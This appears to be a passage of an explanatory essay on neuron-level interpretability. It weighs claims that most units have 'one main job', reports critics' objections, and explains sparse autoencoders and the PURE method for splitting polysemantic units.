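In a preliminary audit of a language model, about 90% of neurons had what Cammarata calls "one main job", counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata notes that the share depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as a single thing, and treats the figure as a rough guide. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise found that most neurons in a language model have a single dominant function, though some are truly polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

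Having one main function is a much weaker property than detecting a class. Suppose a vision unit detects V shapes perfectly and responds to nothing else. It is active on 5,000 of 100,000 photographs, including 160 of the 200 that show the front of a car. Its recall for car fronts is 80%, but its precision is only 3.2%.

Detecting a class can be a unit's "main job" even if the unit does it poorly. The phrase "main job" doesn't specify how many cars a car unit must respond to, and "main" allows the unit to respond more weakly to other things. Cammarata finds that these weaker responses are mostly related to the strong ones. La Rosa and colleagues, however, judged that only about 15% of the units they inspected had related concepts in all five activation ranges, so part of the disagreement may be about what each side counts as related.

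The published objections to the essay are mostly about larger issues than vision units. *Media Monitor* reports three:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier.
- Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the leading models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.
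- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall outlook for interpretability.

Potts's objection applies to the vision results as much as to the rest, because Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and gives no counts that others could check against their own. Hilton's figure is for the leading models. InceptionV1 is tiny by comparison, so his figure could be right even if a person could understand nearly all of InceptionV1. Nanda's remark is about the importance of the results rather than their accuracy. In their reported objections, none of the three disputes the V shape, the lack of a reader for the car signal or the 99–100% figure.

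Cammarata told *MIT Technology Review* that some people had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. This concession is important for the question of object classes because the combinations Fong and Vedaldi learned in Net2Vec usually matched a concept better than the best single unit did.

### Splitting activations into more features than units

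Sparse autoencoders are the main tool that researchers developed to undo superposition. In a convolutional network, the input is the list *a* of all the units' activations at one position. The autoencoder turns it into a longer list *h* and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = max(0, *Wa* + *c*), â = *Dh* + *d*.

Training chooses *W*, *c*, *D* and *d* to keep

‖*a* − â‖² + λ Σ *h*ₖ

small, usually with a limit on the length of the columns of *D*. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity in *h*, so that only a few of its entries are active at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each entry of *h* stands for one feature, and the matching column of *D* gives its direction in the layer. If a layer really does store cars across four dog units, the autoencoder can give cars an entry of their own.

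In the early layers of InceptionV1, sparse autoencoders found curve features that fill some of the gaps between the orientations that the network's curve units cover. They also split some polysemantic units into features with more consistent meanings. In the last layer, where single units had seemed hopeless to interpret, they produced features that each appear to have one meaning.

The extra curve features are good evidence that a layer can contain something that no single unit represents. The evidence for object classes is weaker because it comes mostly from looking at the images that most excite each feature, and such images made single units look more selective than they were. A feature for monarch butterflies would need the same test as the monarch unit in AlexNet, which measures recall and precision over the whole collection. Features that look cleaner won't necessarily do better on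 this test. Training rewards few active entries and an accurate reconstruction, and a network could achieve both with a feature that responds strongly to some monarchs and misses the others.

Cammarata goes further and suspects that many of these features are products of the autoencoder. The 雷峰网 article reports that, in one comparison, features from a sparse autoencoder responded to a several times broader range of things than the original units did. Experiments on language models show that sparse autoencoders can find apparently meaningful features even when the model has random weights, so studies of convolutional networks also need to test autoencoders on untrained networks. Baek and colleagues found face-selective units in untrained AlexNets, so an autoencoder might well find face features there too.

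*PURE* (2024) splits one unit at a time rather than changing the whole layer. It is based on the hypothesis that a unit becomes polysemantic because several circuits pass through it. For each image that activates the unit, it calculates how much each unit in the layer below contributed. It then groups images with similar contributions and replaces the unit with one virtual unit per group. For example, a unit that responds to cats because of whisker and fur units, and to cars because of headlight and metal units, would become two virtual units, each with its own inputs.

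Tracing its inputs could help decide between the two readings of the cat-and-car unit. If the same earlier units for slanted edges drive its responses to cats, cars, foxes and flames, Cammarata's V-shape reading is probably right. If whiskers and fur account for its responses to cats but contribute nothing to its responses to cars, Olah and colleagues' original reading is right, and the shared shape is a coincidence.
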